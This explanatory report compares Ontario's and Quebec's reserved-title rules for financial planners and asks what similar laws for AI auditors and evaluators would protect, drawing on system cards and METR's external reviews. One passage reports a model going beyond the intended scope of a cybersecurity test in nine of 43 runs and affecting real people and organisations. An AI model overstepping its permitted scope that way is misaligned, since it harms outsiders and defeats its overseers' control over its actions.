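# Reserved professional titles for AI auditors and evaluators: what laws like Ontario's and Quebec's would and would not protect

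## Reserved titles, reserved work and AI safety claims

A reserved title is a professional name that only people with a specified credential may legally use. Ontario and Quebec reserve the title "financial planner", but neither reserves the analysis behind a financial plan. Someone without the credential may still study a client's income, debts and taxes and recommend what to do, as long as they do not use the title or, in Quebec, present themselves as offering financial planning.

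AI evaluation and auditing is a growing occupation with no reserved title. Evaluators test a system to find out what it can do or how it behaves. Auditors check a system, or the company that developed it, against stated criteria and report the result. Developers cite this work when they tell the public that a model is safe to release or does not pose a specific danger. Such statements are safety claims, and a safety claim that goes further than the evaluation supports is an overclaim. Legislators could reserve the title "AI auditor" or "AI evaluator" for people with a credential, as Ontario and Quebec did for planners, and still let anyone do the work. Whether that would make safety claims more reliable depends on what the law restricts and who makes the claims.

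### The name, the offer and the work

A law on a profession can restrict the title people use, the services they offer or the work they do. Quebec's rules on psychology restrict all three. Suppose an unlicensed man in Montreal wants to set up as a therapist.

Under Quebec's Professional Code, the statute behind the province's licensed professions, only members of the profession's regulatory body may use the title "psychologist", according to the Ordre des psychologues du Québec's *What is unlawful practice and what is unauthorized use of a title?*. A non-member who prints the title on a business card is in breach even if he has not yet seen a client.

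A person can stop using a reserved title and still be "holding out", which means presenting himself to the public as having a profession or offering its services. He does this if he rents an office and lets callers believe he has permission to treat them. The Ordre des psychologues du Québec considers it a breach to pretend to be authorized to do reserved work, or to act in a way that makes people believe it. Such a rule covers synonyms, advertisements and conduct that a rule about one word would not.

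Finally, he calls himself a coach, tells every client that he has no licence, and treats them for mental disorders anyway. This is also unlawful, because psychotherapy is a reserved activity, which means that only licensed people may do it, whatever they call themselves. According to the Ordre des psychologues du Québec's *What are unlawful practices and usurpation of title?*, only psychologists, physicians and holders of a psychotherapist's permit may practise it.

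A reserved title, in the strict sense, covers only the name, but everyday usage in Quebec can mislead. Éducaloi, a Quebec organisation that explains the law to the public, describes "professions with reserved titles" as those in which a licence covers both the title and certain activities. For example, anyone may give general advice on nutrition, but advising on diet as treatment for diabetes requires a dietitian's licence.

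A rule that reserves a title is easy to enforce, since the evidence is usually in print, but unqualified people can still do the work under another name. A rule that reserves the work itself is much stronger, but it requires legislators to define the work and shuts out competent people who lack the licence. In AI, those people would include academics, independent security researchers and many of the engineers who test models for the companies that build them.

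The Ordre des psychologues du Québec quotes a definition under which assessing a neuropsychological disorder means making a clinical judgment "and communicating the findings". The same professional examines the patient, forms the opinion and delivers it, which is rarely how AI safety claims are made.

### From a test to a published claim

Developers of advanced models usually publish a system card with each release, a long document that sets out the tests and the developer's conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It makes many safety claims, including Anthropic's assessment that the risk of automated AI research and development, in which a model speeds up the building of further AI, is low.

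The testing came first. Anthropic ran most of the model's evaluations in-house and also brought in outside evaluators. The outside evaluator for AI research was METR, a nonprofit institute that measures what advanced AI systems can do. METR (2026) reported that its assessment drew mainly on material from Anthropic (scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member) and on background knowledge of earlier models. METR also ran a small number of its own tests, including a competition task in AI research, during ten business days of access.

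METR drafted a summary of its findings, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. Anthropic made the overall judgment on risk, concluding that the model "remains well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers" and that its effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends.

People can look at much the same evidence and disagree about this step. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the system card for the next model and wrote that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. He agreed with the decision on biological weapons but objected to the one on a threshold for autonomy, pointing out that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The dispute was over what the numbers were enough to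 show, not how anyone had run the tests.

Anthropic wrote the published conclusions in its own voice, as "we", and gave METR one sentence in the executive summary, about external testing that "produced findings consistent with this assessment". The wording is careful, since findings can be consistent with a conclusion without being strong evidence for it, but a hurried reader may well take it to mean that METR agrees.

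Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next release, Claude Opus 5.5, again described external findings on AI research as "consistent" with the company's determination. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), said more broadly that external evaluators, including METR and a group called Frontier Design, had tested the model before release. Reuters' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026) reported this to newspaper readers as testing by "independent AI safety research groups". All of this was true, but someone who read only that METR had tested the model would not know about two limits METR (2026) had attached to its work. METR had not set out to verify that the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether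 the model reliably behaves as its developers intend.

Those who rely on such claims, including businesses choosing a model, journalists, and officials who apply the laws on advanced AI in California and the European Union, are mostly at the far end of this chain. Few of them could repeat the tests. Anthropic limited direct access to Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, to organisations and individuals it had vetted.

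A title belongs to a person, but in this chain a company, rather than the person who might hold the title, makes the statements that reach the public. The company can also draw on an outsider's authority without using the word "auditor". In the September 1 card, Anthropic called METR's staff "AI safety researchers".

### Who does the evaluating

In-house teams do most of the work, as the September system card shows. Anthropic's staff run what the company calls an automated behavioral audit, which looks for misconduct by a model in thousands of simulated scenarios. The word "audit" matters to a drafter because the developer is checking its own product. In-house teams do publish unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, on overall misaligned behavior. Still, these teams work for the company that wants to release the model,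 and outsiders see what the company chooses to publish.

METR is the obvious example of an independent institute, and its 2026 work for Anthropic shows that "independent" can describe quite different arrangements. METR assessed Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 without payment, and each time Anthropic could edit the draft summary before METR signed off. METR (2026) disclosed this arrangement again with its November results. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the company's reasoning about misalignment for METR, was written under different terms. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

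METR saw far more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but under heavier restrictions. Although METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers at least know that evidence is missing.

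Even so, METR does not simply approve developers' claims. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's February 2026 claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. The limits on METR's work came from contracts, access and time, and a credential for its staff would not have changed them.

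The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models for dangerous abilities, and Anthropic has included AISI's cybersecurity tests in a system card alongside its own. In August 2026, AISI separately reported problems during a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. A government evaluator can therefore reveal behavior that a developer must answer for, but its own test design can also contribute to the problem.

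Audit firms mostly assess how companies manage their AI work. Schellman, an American firm, certified Anthropic in January 2025 against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. An auditor applying that standard checks whether the company has policies, assigned responsibilities and procedures for handling risk, and whether it follows them. The certificate is useful evidence about management, but it does not establish that a particular model cannot help someone build a weapon. Testing for that is a different kind of work, though both are called AI audits.

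### Canadian law in December 2026

No federal or provincial law in force in Canada appears to restrict who may evaluate an AI system or call themselves an AI auditor. This is less certain for provincial law than for federal law, because provincial rules on AI are spread across privacy, employment and public administration laws. A drafter should search the relevant province's statutes before relying on it. Private bodies award credentials in AI audit, but these are voluntary. General professional law still applies, so an evaluator who signs as a professional engineer or a chartered professional accountant needs the corresponding licence, whatever she is testing.

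Canada came closest to a rule on AI auditors with the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which the federal government introduced in 2022 as part of Bill C-27. Under the bill, a minister who suspected a contravention could have ordered the company responsible to conduct an audit or hire an independent auditor. Either way, the auditor would have needed qualifications set by regulation. This narrow rule about work would have covered audits the minister ordered, but not the voluntary evaluations on which most safety claims rest. Bill C-27 died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Bill C-36*.

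The government has not revived AIDA. It released a national strategy called "AI for All" in June 2026, and lawyers interviewed about it expected safeguards to arrive through several laws instead of one (Mach, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy*). The bills already before Parliament fit that forecast. Bill C-34 would require companies behind AI chatbots to act "responsibly" and to have crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*). The government has also recently proposed a ban on deepfakes in elections (The Logic, 2026).

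Bill C-36 succeeds the privacy half of Bill C-27. It would regulate automated decision-making and create a new data protection commission, but it does not bring AIDA back (AI Governance Tracker). The bill had its first reading on June 15 and no activity at second reading by late August (Parliament of Canada, *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act*, 2026). It was still pending on September 19, when Rijo (2026) reported on its proposed penalties in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*.

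Provinces regulate AI in other ways. Since January 2026, larger employers in Ontario have had to disclose in public job postings when they use AI to screen applicants. Quebec's private-sector privacy law requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated. In November, Saskatchewan introduced a bill on deceptive AI content that would require people to disclose their use of AI in certain circumstances (Kervin, 2026, *Saskatchewan introduces bill targeting deceptive AI content*). These measures put duties on people who use AI or publish its output, but apparently anyone in Ontario or Quebec could still start work as an "AI safety auditor" without permission.

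### When a law protects a safety claim

A gap in the law is not by itself a reason to fill it. A law protects a safety claim if it makes people less likely to make false or overstated claims, or makes others less likely to believe them.

A law can meet the first condition by constraining the people who make claims, for instance by punishing overclaims or requiring a signature from someone who is free to refuse. It can meet the second by giving buyers and journalists some reason to discount claims from people without the title, but this works only if they know that the title stands for tested competence and check for it. A respected title can also backfire, because it lends weight to whatever its holder is associated with, including exaggerated claims.

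A developer could hire a competent evaluator to measure how well a model does AI research, receive an accurate report, and then announce that independent experts have confirmed the model is safe. The announcement would mislead the public even though the test was sound and the evaluator was qualified. A law protects people from such an announcement only if it gives the developer a reason not to publish it or gives readers a reason to doubt it.

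## How Ontario decides who may be called a financial planner

Ontario's *Financial Professionals Title Protection Act, 2019* reserves the titles "financial planner" and "financial advisor". The Act took effect on March 28, 2022, together with a more detailed rule on credentials, according to *Rule 2020* from the Financial Services Regulatory Authority of Ontario (FSRA). FSRA is a provincial agency that also regulates insurance, mortgage brokers and pension plans.

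Until then, Ontario had no general rules on who could use either title. In a survey that FSRA commissioned in 2020, however, 56% of respondents thought that planners and advisors already held government-regulated credentials.

FSRA approves and oversees organisations called credentialing bodies, which examine, supervise and discipline the people who use the titles. The province does not license planners itself.

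### The ban and the names it covers

Section 2 of the Act prohibits individuals from using the title "Financial Planner", its French equivalent "planificateur financier", abbreviations, equivalents in other languages, or any title that "could reasonably be confused with" it. The exception is for individuals who hold an approved financial planning credential, in good standing, from an approved credentialing body. Section 3 does the same for "Financial Advisor".

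"Good standing" takes more than passing an exam once. A planner who stops doing the continuing education her credentialing body requires can lose the right to the title, even if no client has complained about her.

The wording on confusion is the hardest to apply. FSRA's supervision guidance, *Financial Professionals Title Protection* (2022), describes patterns of titles that are too close to the protected ones instead of giving a complete list. A title is too close to "Financial Planner" if it adds a word before, after or in the middle of that phrase, or if it follows "Financial Planning" with a word such as "Consultant", "Manager" or "Guru". The patterns for "Financial Advisor" work the same way.

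Suppose a woman in Ottawa with no credential is choosing a title for her website. She can't use "Senior Financial Planner", which is one of FSRA's examples of a restricted title, or "Financial Planning Coach". She also can't use "Financial Security Advisor", because it only adds a word to the middle of the other protected title, "Financial Advisor". FSRA gave that example in a handout for life insurance agents.

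The current guidance does not prohibit "Wealth Manager", which matches none of the banned patterns. An earlier draft of FSRA's *Financial Professionals Title Protection* guidance listed it among titles that people would probably not confuse with the protected ones, along with "Financial Consultant", "Money Coach" and "Retirement Guru". FSRA's *Financial Professionals Title Protection Framework Second Consultation Summary Report* says some commenters objected that such a list would be a safe harbour for people trying to get around the law. FSRA deleted the list but did not add any of those titles to the banned patterns. The woman in Ottawa can no longer cite the list in her defence, but FSRA has not told her to stop using the title.

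It is less certain whether she may use "Retirement Planner." All the patterns contain the word "financial" or an abbreviation of it, so none covers this title. The deleted list did not cover it either, though it included "Retirement Coach" and four other retirement titles. She could probably use it for now, since FSRA's *Financial Professionals Title Protection Framework Application and Supervision Guidance Consultation Summary Report* explains that FSRA would focus at first on titles "very similar" to the protected ones. But many people who hire a retirement planner want roughly what a financial planner provides, and FSRA could argue that the two titles are easy to confuse.

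If she disputed that, the guidance would not settle the matter, because FSRA decides such cases on their facts and the tribunal that hears challenges can substitute its own opinion for FSRA's. Commenters suggested testing the examples on consumer focus groups, which would have given both sides some evidence. FSRA replied only that it would consider more research as required.

The legal test also compares one title with another. A client who hears "wealth manager" and assumes that the person has passed a planning exam is wrong about the person's qualifications, but may not have confused the title with "financial planner". For the same reason, a ban on "AI auditor" with the same wording would probably not cover "AI safety researchers", Anthropic's phrase for METR's staff.

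### Approving the credentialing bodies

Sections 4 to 8 of the Act govern approvals. FSRA's chief executive may approve an organisation only if it meets the criteria in FSRA's rules and pays a fee. The chief executive approves each of the organisation's credentials separately, may attach conditions to the organisation's approval at any time, and may revoke approvals for non-compliance. FSRA must publish current lists of approved organisations and credentials.

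FSRA's *Financial Professionals Title Protection Act, 2019 General Rule* sets out the criteria. An applicant must show that its governance serves the public interest, that it has the expertise and money to run a credential, that its own staff follow a code of ethics, and that it can oversee the people it certifies. Once approved, it must keep its curriculum up to date, respond to complaints from the public and run a transparent and impartial disciplinary process. It must also publish the names of everyone who holds its approved credentials, with information on disciplinary action, and give the same information to FSRA, which uses it for an online search page called the Check Credentials Tool.

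FSRA counted five approved bodies and thirteen approved credentials in its supervision plan for 2025–2026. The notices in FSRA's *Financial Planners and Financial Advisors Eblasts*, which run to June 2026, do not announce any later approval. FSRA's *What’s the value of title protection to you as a Financial Planner* lists six credentials for planners and seven for advisors:

| Credentialing body | Credentials for "Financial Planner" | Credentials for "Financial Advisor" |
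|---|---|---|
| FP Canada | Certified Financial Planner; Qualified Associate Financial Planner | None |
| Institute for Advanced Financial Education | Chartered Life Underwriter | Professional Financial Advisor |
| Canadian Securities Institute | Personal Financial Planner | None |
| Canadian Institute of Financial Planning | Registered Retirement Consultant; Chartered Financial Planner | Registered Financial and Retirement Advisor; Registered Retirement Analyst |
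| Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO) | None | Registered Representative; Mutual Fund Dealing Representative; Portfolio Manager; Associate Portfolio Manager |

Two of the planner credentials, Certified Financial Planner and Chartered Financial Planner, may confuse consumers because they come from different bodies but have the same initials.

The list has grown since December 2023, when FSRA counted four bodies, nine credentials and about 17,000 people entitled to use the titles. The largest addition was CIRO, which oversees investment and mutual fund dealers. Investment Executive's *CIRO approved as credentialing body under Ontario title protection* reported that people in four of CIRO's registration categories can call themselves financial advisors. Someone registered to sell mutual funds therefore qualifies for the title through that registration.

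FSRA intended to build on existing credentials and licences so that it could set minimum standards without creating a new licensing system or unnecessary costs, according to a separate draft of its *Financial Professionals Title Protection* guidance, on applications. The drawback is that a title is only as demanding as the easiest credential that qualifies someone to use it. *Latest credential undermines title regulation, advocates say* (Schriver, 2022) reported criticism of the Designated Financial Services Advisor, a new credential from the Canadian Securities Institute with requirements very similar to those people in the investment industry already had to meet. FSRA later removed this credential from the list, effective November 22, 2024, but did so at the institute's request. FSRA noted that most of the people affected had another approved credential and would no longer pay duplicate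 fees.

### How FSRA supervises the supervisors

Section 5 makes each credentialing body responsible for overseeing its own credential holders. FSRA states in its guidance that the Act gives it no authority over their conduct. If a client complains to FSRA about a credentialed planner's advice, FSRA passes the complaint to the planner's credentialing body. That body can take away the credential, and the title with it, but it cannot stop the planner from giving advice.

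FSRA itself supervises the organisations, which file a return every March with data on complaints and discipline. It examines the organisations it considers riskier, taking into account complaints, past breaches, finances and the number of credential holders.

In its 2025–2026 review, FSRA reported that one credentialing body was not routinely checking whether other regulators had disciplined its credential holders. It also found that a body had missed its own deadlines for handling complaints, and that a body's website sometimes omitted disciplinary actions or listed them inaccurately. FSRA told the bodies to fix these problems but did not name the bodies in its report, so clients cannot tell whether their planner's credentialing body is one of them.

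FP Canada (2026) had asked FSRA in January for a clear timeline for deficient credentialing bodies to fix their problems and for public reporting of the changes. FP Canada is a credentialing body too, so it has an interest in exposing its competitors' failings, but the request is reasonable. The public can learn very little from a title if one of the bodies that credential its holders is not doing its job and nobody outside the regulator knows which one.

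Several commenters told FSRA in its first consultation that having more than one credentialing body could lead to different versions of the curriculum, the standard of care and the oversight of conduct. FSRA replied in a later round that rigid requirements could reduce the number of bodies and the choice of credentials, and it chose a flexible approach. Both points seem right to some degree.

### What planners and advisors have to know

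FSRA's rule requires both groups to deal with clients competently, professionally, fairly, honestly and in good faith. Both must also pass an exam on the whole curriculum, follow a code of ethics and keep up their education. Both study the Canadian financial market, conflicts of interest, and how to collect clients' information and identify their needs.

A financial planner's curriculum is broader than a financial advisor's. It must cover estate planning, tax, retirement, investment, financial management and insurance, and must teach the student to develop and present an integrated plan. An advisor's curriculum covers "the products and services provided by the individual" and need not teach the student to prepare an integrated plan.

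Under the draft FSRA guidance on applications, a planning program should teach all six fields comprehensively and explain how they affect one another. An advising program should give students a general understanding of common investment products, in-depth knowledge of at least one, and adequate knowledge of subjects such as tax and retirement where these are relevant to a product they might recommend.

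FP Canada explains to its members that a Certified Financial Planner may not call herself a financial advisor unless she also has an approved advising credential. Ontario treats the titles as names for two different jobs, even though the planning credential is broader and clients may well think the jobs are the same.

These standards all cover people and their training. The rule does not set out how to make a financial plan, what evidence a planner should keep, or when a plan is too weak to give to a client. Each credentialing body deals with those questions, if at all, through its professional standards and complaints process. This would be a serious limitation in an AI law copied from Ontario's rule, which could require evaluators to study test design without setting any standard for the test behind a particular safety claim.

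### The transition periods

Thousands of people were already using the titles when the law arrived, and FSRA gave some of them time to qualify. Anyone who was using a protected title immediately before January 1, 2020, and kept using it until FSRA's rule took effect on March 28, 2022, could continue using that title for a limited time. Someone who first used the title "financial planner" in February 2020 needed a credential from the day the rule took effect.

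Advisors had a two-year transition period, which ended on March 28, 2024. Planners had four years, until March 28, 2026. FSRA first proposed three years for advisors and five for planners, but shortened both periods after commenters argued that they were too long.

Some commenters also wanted people in the transition to add a word such as "candidate" to their title. FSRA did not adopt the idea, reasoning that the shorter periods would minimise the need for disclosure. For up to four years, people without an approved credential could therefore lawfully use the title "Financial Planner", and clients would have had to check credentials to know who had one.

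The transition period ended in March 2026. FSRA's *Final reminder* warned that anyone still using the planner title without an approved credential after that deadline could face enforcement. The title has therefore had its full legal meaning for less than nine months, and earlier evidence comes from a time when the law was only partly in effect.

### Compliance orders, with no fine in the Act

Sections 9 and 10 of the Act prohibit any person or entity from falsely claiming to be an approved credentialing body or falsely claiming that a credential it offers is approved. A training company can still sell an unapproved certificate in financial planning, as long as it does not claim that FSRA has approved it.

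If the woman in Ottawa used the title "Senior Financial Planner" anyway, FSRA would probably learn of it from a complaint or a credentialing body. Under section 11, its staff could visit her office at a reasonable time, question her employees, and take away records to copy. They could not use force, or enter a home without the occupier's consent.

Under section 12, if FSRA's chief executive believes she is breaking the Act, he can propose an order telling her to stop or to put things right. She must receive written notice with reasons, and then has 15 days to ask in writing for a hearing before the Financial Services Tribunal. The chief executive can make the order if she doesn't ask for a hearing. If she asks for one, the Tribunal can uphold the proposal, change it or replace it with its own decision. Where delay might harm the public, the chief executive can make a temporary order immediately,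 without warning her. Section 13 requires FSRA to publish her name and the details of any compliance order.

The Act itself provides for no fines and has no separate remedy for ignoring an order. It defines a legal requirement to include a requirement imposed by an order, so its remedy for breaking an order is apparently another order. Any stronger remedy would have to come from elsewhere in Ontario law.

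The Government of Ontario's *Financial Services Regulatory Authority of Ontario Act, 2016*, which governs the regulator (FSRA), makes it an offence to retaliate against a whistle-blower. An individual can face a fine of up to $500,000 and a year in prison, and a corporation can face a fine of up to $1 million. A firm that fires an employee for confidentially reporting a fake financial planner to FSRA therefore risks a fine of up to $1 million, while the fake planner risks an order to change his title.

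FSRA cannot fill the gap itself, because the same statute bars it from making rules on administrative penalties. General legislation might still matter, particularly the Provincial Offences Act, which governs prosecutions under Ontario statutes, so a lawyer should check it before advising that misusing the title can never lead to a fine.

In 2020, before the law took effect, some commenters warned FSRA that a compliance order would not be enough to deter people from using the titles without a credential. FSRA replied to similar concerns in 2021 that it had the authority to issue such orders and was implementing the framework as the Act laid it out.

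The same regulator can do more when the law restricts who may do the work. In May 2025, FSRA announced a $50,000 penalty and a compliance order against a man who had acted as an insurance agent without a licence (FSRA, 2025). FSRA had given notice of the case in January 2023 and he had asked for a hearing, so even this took more than two years. But he had to pay, and using a different job title would not have exempted him.

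### What the Act leaves open

The Act does not restrict who may do financial planning, and it does not define the term. Other laws apply to some of what an uncredentialed planner might do, such as selling insurance or securities, but they apply whatever title the planner uses.

Using the title is also optional. FP Canada tells its members that the Act controls who may use the two titles but does not require individuals to use them or employers to adopt them. This makes the title a weaker signal, because someone without it may be unqualified or may be a fully qualified planner whose employer prefers "wealth manager". FP Canada strongly encourages its members to use the title for this reason.

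FAIR Canada's *Consultation on the Updated Proposed Financial Professionals Title Protection Application Guidance*, a submission from a charity that represents investors, criticised the legislation as "too narrowly focused on protecting titles, as opposed to consumers". FSRA's legal mandate supports that criticism. Its statutory objects include deterring deceptive conduct in most of the sectors it regulates, and in financial services they also include protecting consumers' rights and interests. For the title law, however, the Government of Ontario replaced those objects with the single object of administering and enforcing the Act.

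The most important omission for AI is that the ban on using the titles does not cover companies. Sections 2 and 3 apply to an "individual", whereas sections 9 and 10, on false claims of approval, apply to any "person or entity", so the drafters evidently knew how to cover companies. A firm can put "financial planning" in its name or advertising without breaching section 2, but an uncredentialed employee who signs letters as a financial planner is in breach. FSRA has approached insurers and the agencies that sell their policies about their agents' titles, but it describes this as education and asks them for commitments.

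The ban may not cover software either, because it applies to individuals, and a program marketed as a "financial planner" is not one. One commenter asked FSRA whether the framework would capture digital planning tools. A law for AI auditors that copied Ontario's wording would prohibit an evaluator from misusing the title on her business card, but it would not prohibit a developer from announcing an "independent AI audit" of its own model.

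## How Quebec restricts both the title and the offer of the service

Suppose the woman in Ottawa moves her business across the river to Gatineau, Quebec, still without a credential. She takes "Senior Financial Planner" off her website and writes that she offers "financial planning services". This is illegal in Quebec, but it would probably be legal in Ontario, where the ban covers titles and not descriptions of what someone does.

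Section 56 of *An Act respecting the distribution of financial products and services* (1998), as published in the province's official journal, the Gazette officielle du Québec, restricts both the title and the offer of the service. People without the right certificate may not use the title "financial planner" or purport "to offer financial planning services". The second ban, a rule against holding out, is easy to overlook. The Office des professions du Québec oversees the province's professional orders, which license and discipline professionals such as physicians and notaries. Its *Avis sur l'opportunité de constituer un ordre professionnel des planificateurs financiers* (2008) explained the ban on offering, but a later passage said that the system rested only on reserving the title.

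Anyone may still do the work, because the Office reads section 56 as a rule only about how people describe themselves. If the woman prepares tax returns and a client asks how much he can afford to spend in retirement, she may collect his documents, run projections and write him a plan. The Ordre des administrateurs agréés du Québec, which licenses chartered administrators, told the province's finance ministry in *Commentaires sur l'application de la Loi sur la distribution de produits* (2015) that someone without the title can give the same advice, use the same software and hand over the same reports as someone who has it.

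How she may advertise that work is less clear. The Ordre thought there were dozens of ways to offer planning implicitly, such as offering advice on a client's wealth or offering to put his financial future in perspective. The Office was more cautious, warning that the ban might also cover services that amount to financial planning but that nobody calls by that name. The Act does not define financial planning, so it does not settle the disagreement. She could probably offer help with credit card debt, but offering a written plan that covers tax, insurance, investments and retirement amounts to offering financial planning, whatever she calls it.

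Lawyers have had to work out their own tests for what counts as financial planning. In *Confusing array of advisor titles*, a trade press article from before Ontario's law took effect, Martinez interviewed Christopher Richter, a Montreal lawyer whose clients regularly asked him about the title rules. Richter looked at whether the advice concerned one product or several parts of a person's situation. The more general the advice, the more likely he was to treat it as financial planning, though he said there was "always a grey line".

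### A profession defined by its name

Section 11 defines a financial planner as "a natural person who uses the title of financial planner". This definition determines how broadly the law applies, even though it looks circular. A comparison with another occupation in the same Act shows this.

Section 10 defines a claims adjuster as someone who investigates insured losses, appraises damage and negotiates settlements. Section 12 prohibits anyone without a certificate from acting as, or purporting to be, any of the "representatives" the Act covers, including adjusters and planners. This prohibition is much stronger for adjusters because the Act defines the two occupations differently. Acting as an adjuster means doing an adjuster's work, so section 12 reserves that work, while acting as a planner means only using the title.

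Legislators defined planners by their title, so they did not have to define planning itself, which has proved difficult. When the Office consulted the industry, respondents agreed that planning was advice, followed a structured process and covered several aspects of a person's wealth. They disagreed about whether it included recommending or selling particular products. More than 90% of planners also offered services that belonged to other regulated financial occupations, and people who sold investments already had to study a client's needs and tolerance for risk.

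The Office described two attempts to deal with this problem elsewhere. In 1991, a committee of British Columbia's legislature recommended regulating planners through their title, so that the law would not accidentally cover a bank manager or accountant who occasionally gave similar help. Nevada defined a planner by the work, as someone who is paid to advise on investments or future income, or who claims to be qualified to do so. The Office thought this definition was inaccurate and made it harder to tell planners from investment advisers.

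The drawback of Quebec's approach is that people can avoid a planner's duties by not using the title. Section 16 requires representatives to be honest, loyal and competent. Someone who plans without the title and holds no other certificate is not a representative, so she does not owe clients those duties under this Act, though general civil law still applies to her. If an AI law defined an "AI auditor" as a person who uses that title, an evaluator could escape the law's code of conduct by changing her job title.

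The definition also leaves unclear which offers of service are banned. Section 11 identifies planners but does not define "financial planning services", the words a prosecutor would have to apply to the woman's website.

A computer program cannot be a planner, because a planner must be a natural person. But a company that advertised its software as a financial planning service could be in breach of section 56 in Quebec. That section applies to any "person", and the exception that section 101 makes for certain firms would be pointless if section 56 did not cover firms. Ontario's ban applies only to individuals, so it would not cover the company.

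### The duties that come with the certificate

The section numbers here are those of the Act as Quebec passed it in 1998. Quebec has amended it several times since, so a drafter should read the current consolidation before copying any wording. The main prohibition appears to remain in force. The Office quoted section 56 with the same two bans in 2008, and *Financial planning*, the current guidance from Quebec's financial regulator, the Autorité des marchés financiers (AMF), still refers to people who "purport to offer financial planning services". The AMF now issues the certificates, which a separate bureau did in 1998.

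To get one, the woman in Gatineau would first need a diploma from the Institut québécois de planification financière, now called the Institute of Financial Planning. Section 57 makes the Institute the only credentialing body, whereas Ontario has several. Martinez listed the steps as a bachelor's degree, a university-level planning program and a four-hour exam, with an alternative route for people with equivalent education and experience.

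Candidates need more than the diploma to use the title. The AMF normally requires them to apply within six years of passing the exam. Those who wait longer must show that their skills are current, for example with 40 units of professional development, or retake the exam.

Under section 14, she must then work for a registered firm, join an independent partnership or register as an independent representative. Each option requires liability insurance. A firm must maintain its own and make sure that representatives who are not its employees are also insured. Under section 83, the regulator must suspend the registration of a firm that lets its insurance lapse.

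Section 80 makes the firm responsible for any injury a representative's fault causes to a client in the course of the work, although the firm can try to recover the money from the representative. A client who receives a careless plan can therefore claim against an insured business as well as the person who wrote it. Section 85 requires the firm and its executives to oversee representatives' conduct. Ontario's title law has no similar provisions, and neither would an AI law that copied it.

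A disciplinary body also supervises the planner directly. In 2008, the Office listed sanctions including reprimands, fines, repayment of money, and temporary or permanent removal. Martinez reported fines of up to $50,000 per offence, while Ontario's title law provides for no fines.

Quebec's Bill 92 received assent on June 4, 2025, according to *Bill 92 Quebec takes another step towards modernizing its financial sector framework*, a bulletin from the law firm Blakes. The bill merged the planners' disciplinary body, the Chambre de la sécurité financière, with the body for property and casualty insurance to form the Chambre de l'assurance. Planners are still members of the merged body, but the bill moved oversight of mutual fund representatives to CIRO, the national investment regulator.

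That weakens one advantage of the old arrangement. The former Chambre told Martinez that when it caught someone misbehaving in insurance or planning, that person lost their other certifications too. About 85% of planners were also registered to sell mutual funds, insurance or scholarship plans. A planner who sells mutual funds now answers to two organisations, so the system works as well as before only if they share information.

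The Chambre de l'assurance's *Code de déontologie des représentants en assurance de personnes* (2026), revised in May, covers planners as well as insurance representatives. Article 9 bars them from taking on work they are not prepared for without getting help. Article 10 prohibits false claims about their own competence or the effectiveness of their services, and article 16 prohibits incomplete, false or misleading statements made by any means. Article 16 is the closest thing in Quebec's system to a rule against overclaims. A similar rule in an AI law would be more useful than the reserved title, but if it bound only certificate holders, as article 16 does, it would not cover most AI safety claims, which developers publish in their own name.

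The code also makes it harder for an unauthorised person to practise under a planner's certificate. Under article 51, a planner may not pay an unauthorised person to act as a planner, or accept payment from an unauthorised person who is acting as one.

Finally, section 15 prevents anyone who breaches section 12 or 14 from claiming or receiving payment for the services. If the woman in Gatineau called herself a financial planner and a client refused to pay, she apparently could not force him to.

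But section 15 does not mention section 56. If she never used the title and only advertised planning services, a court would have to decide whether she had purported to be a planner, which section 12 prohibits, or only to offer planning, which it does not prohibit. If she did neither, section 15 would not stop her from charging for a plan, however bad it was. A rule about fees would also not affect evaluators who work without payment, as METR did for Anthropic.

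### When a firm may advertise planning

Under section 101, a firm may call itself a financial planning firm only if it works solely in that field and all its representatives are financial planners. Any other firm may advertise financial planning services if it acts through a financial planner.

Suppose a bank in Quebec City has 40 advisers, one of whom is a certified planner. The bank can't call itself a financial planning firm, but it can advertise financial planning as long as it provides the service through the planner. If it sends clients who answer the advertisement to the other 39 advisers, it doesn't seem to be acting through a planner.

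Richter gave a similar example. If a firm's pamphlet seems to offer planning, the firm needs a licensed planner. He thought this was rarely a problem for teams that already included planners, but was less clear-cut when a firm started to expand its services.

This improves on Ontario's law, which does not restrict firms' advertising. But section 101 covers only firms that offer a service to clients, so a similar rule for AI would still not apply to a developer that announces an audit of its own model.

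### The list of banned titles

Quebec's regulator lists specific confusing titles, while Ontario has a general test for them. The *Regulation respecting titles similar to the title of financial planner* (1999), also in the Gazette officielle du Québec, names nine titles, including "financial consultant", "financial co-ordinator" and "personal finance planner".

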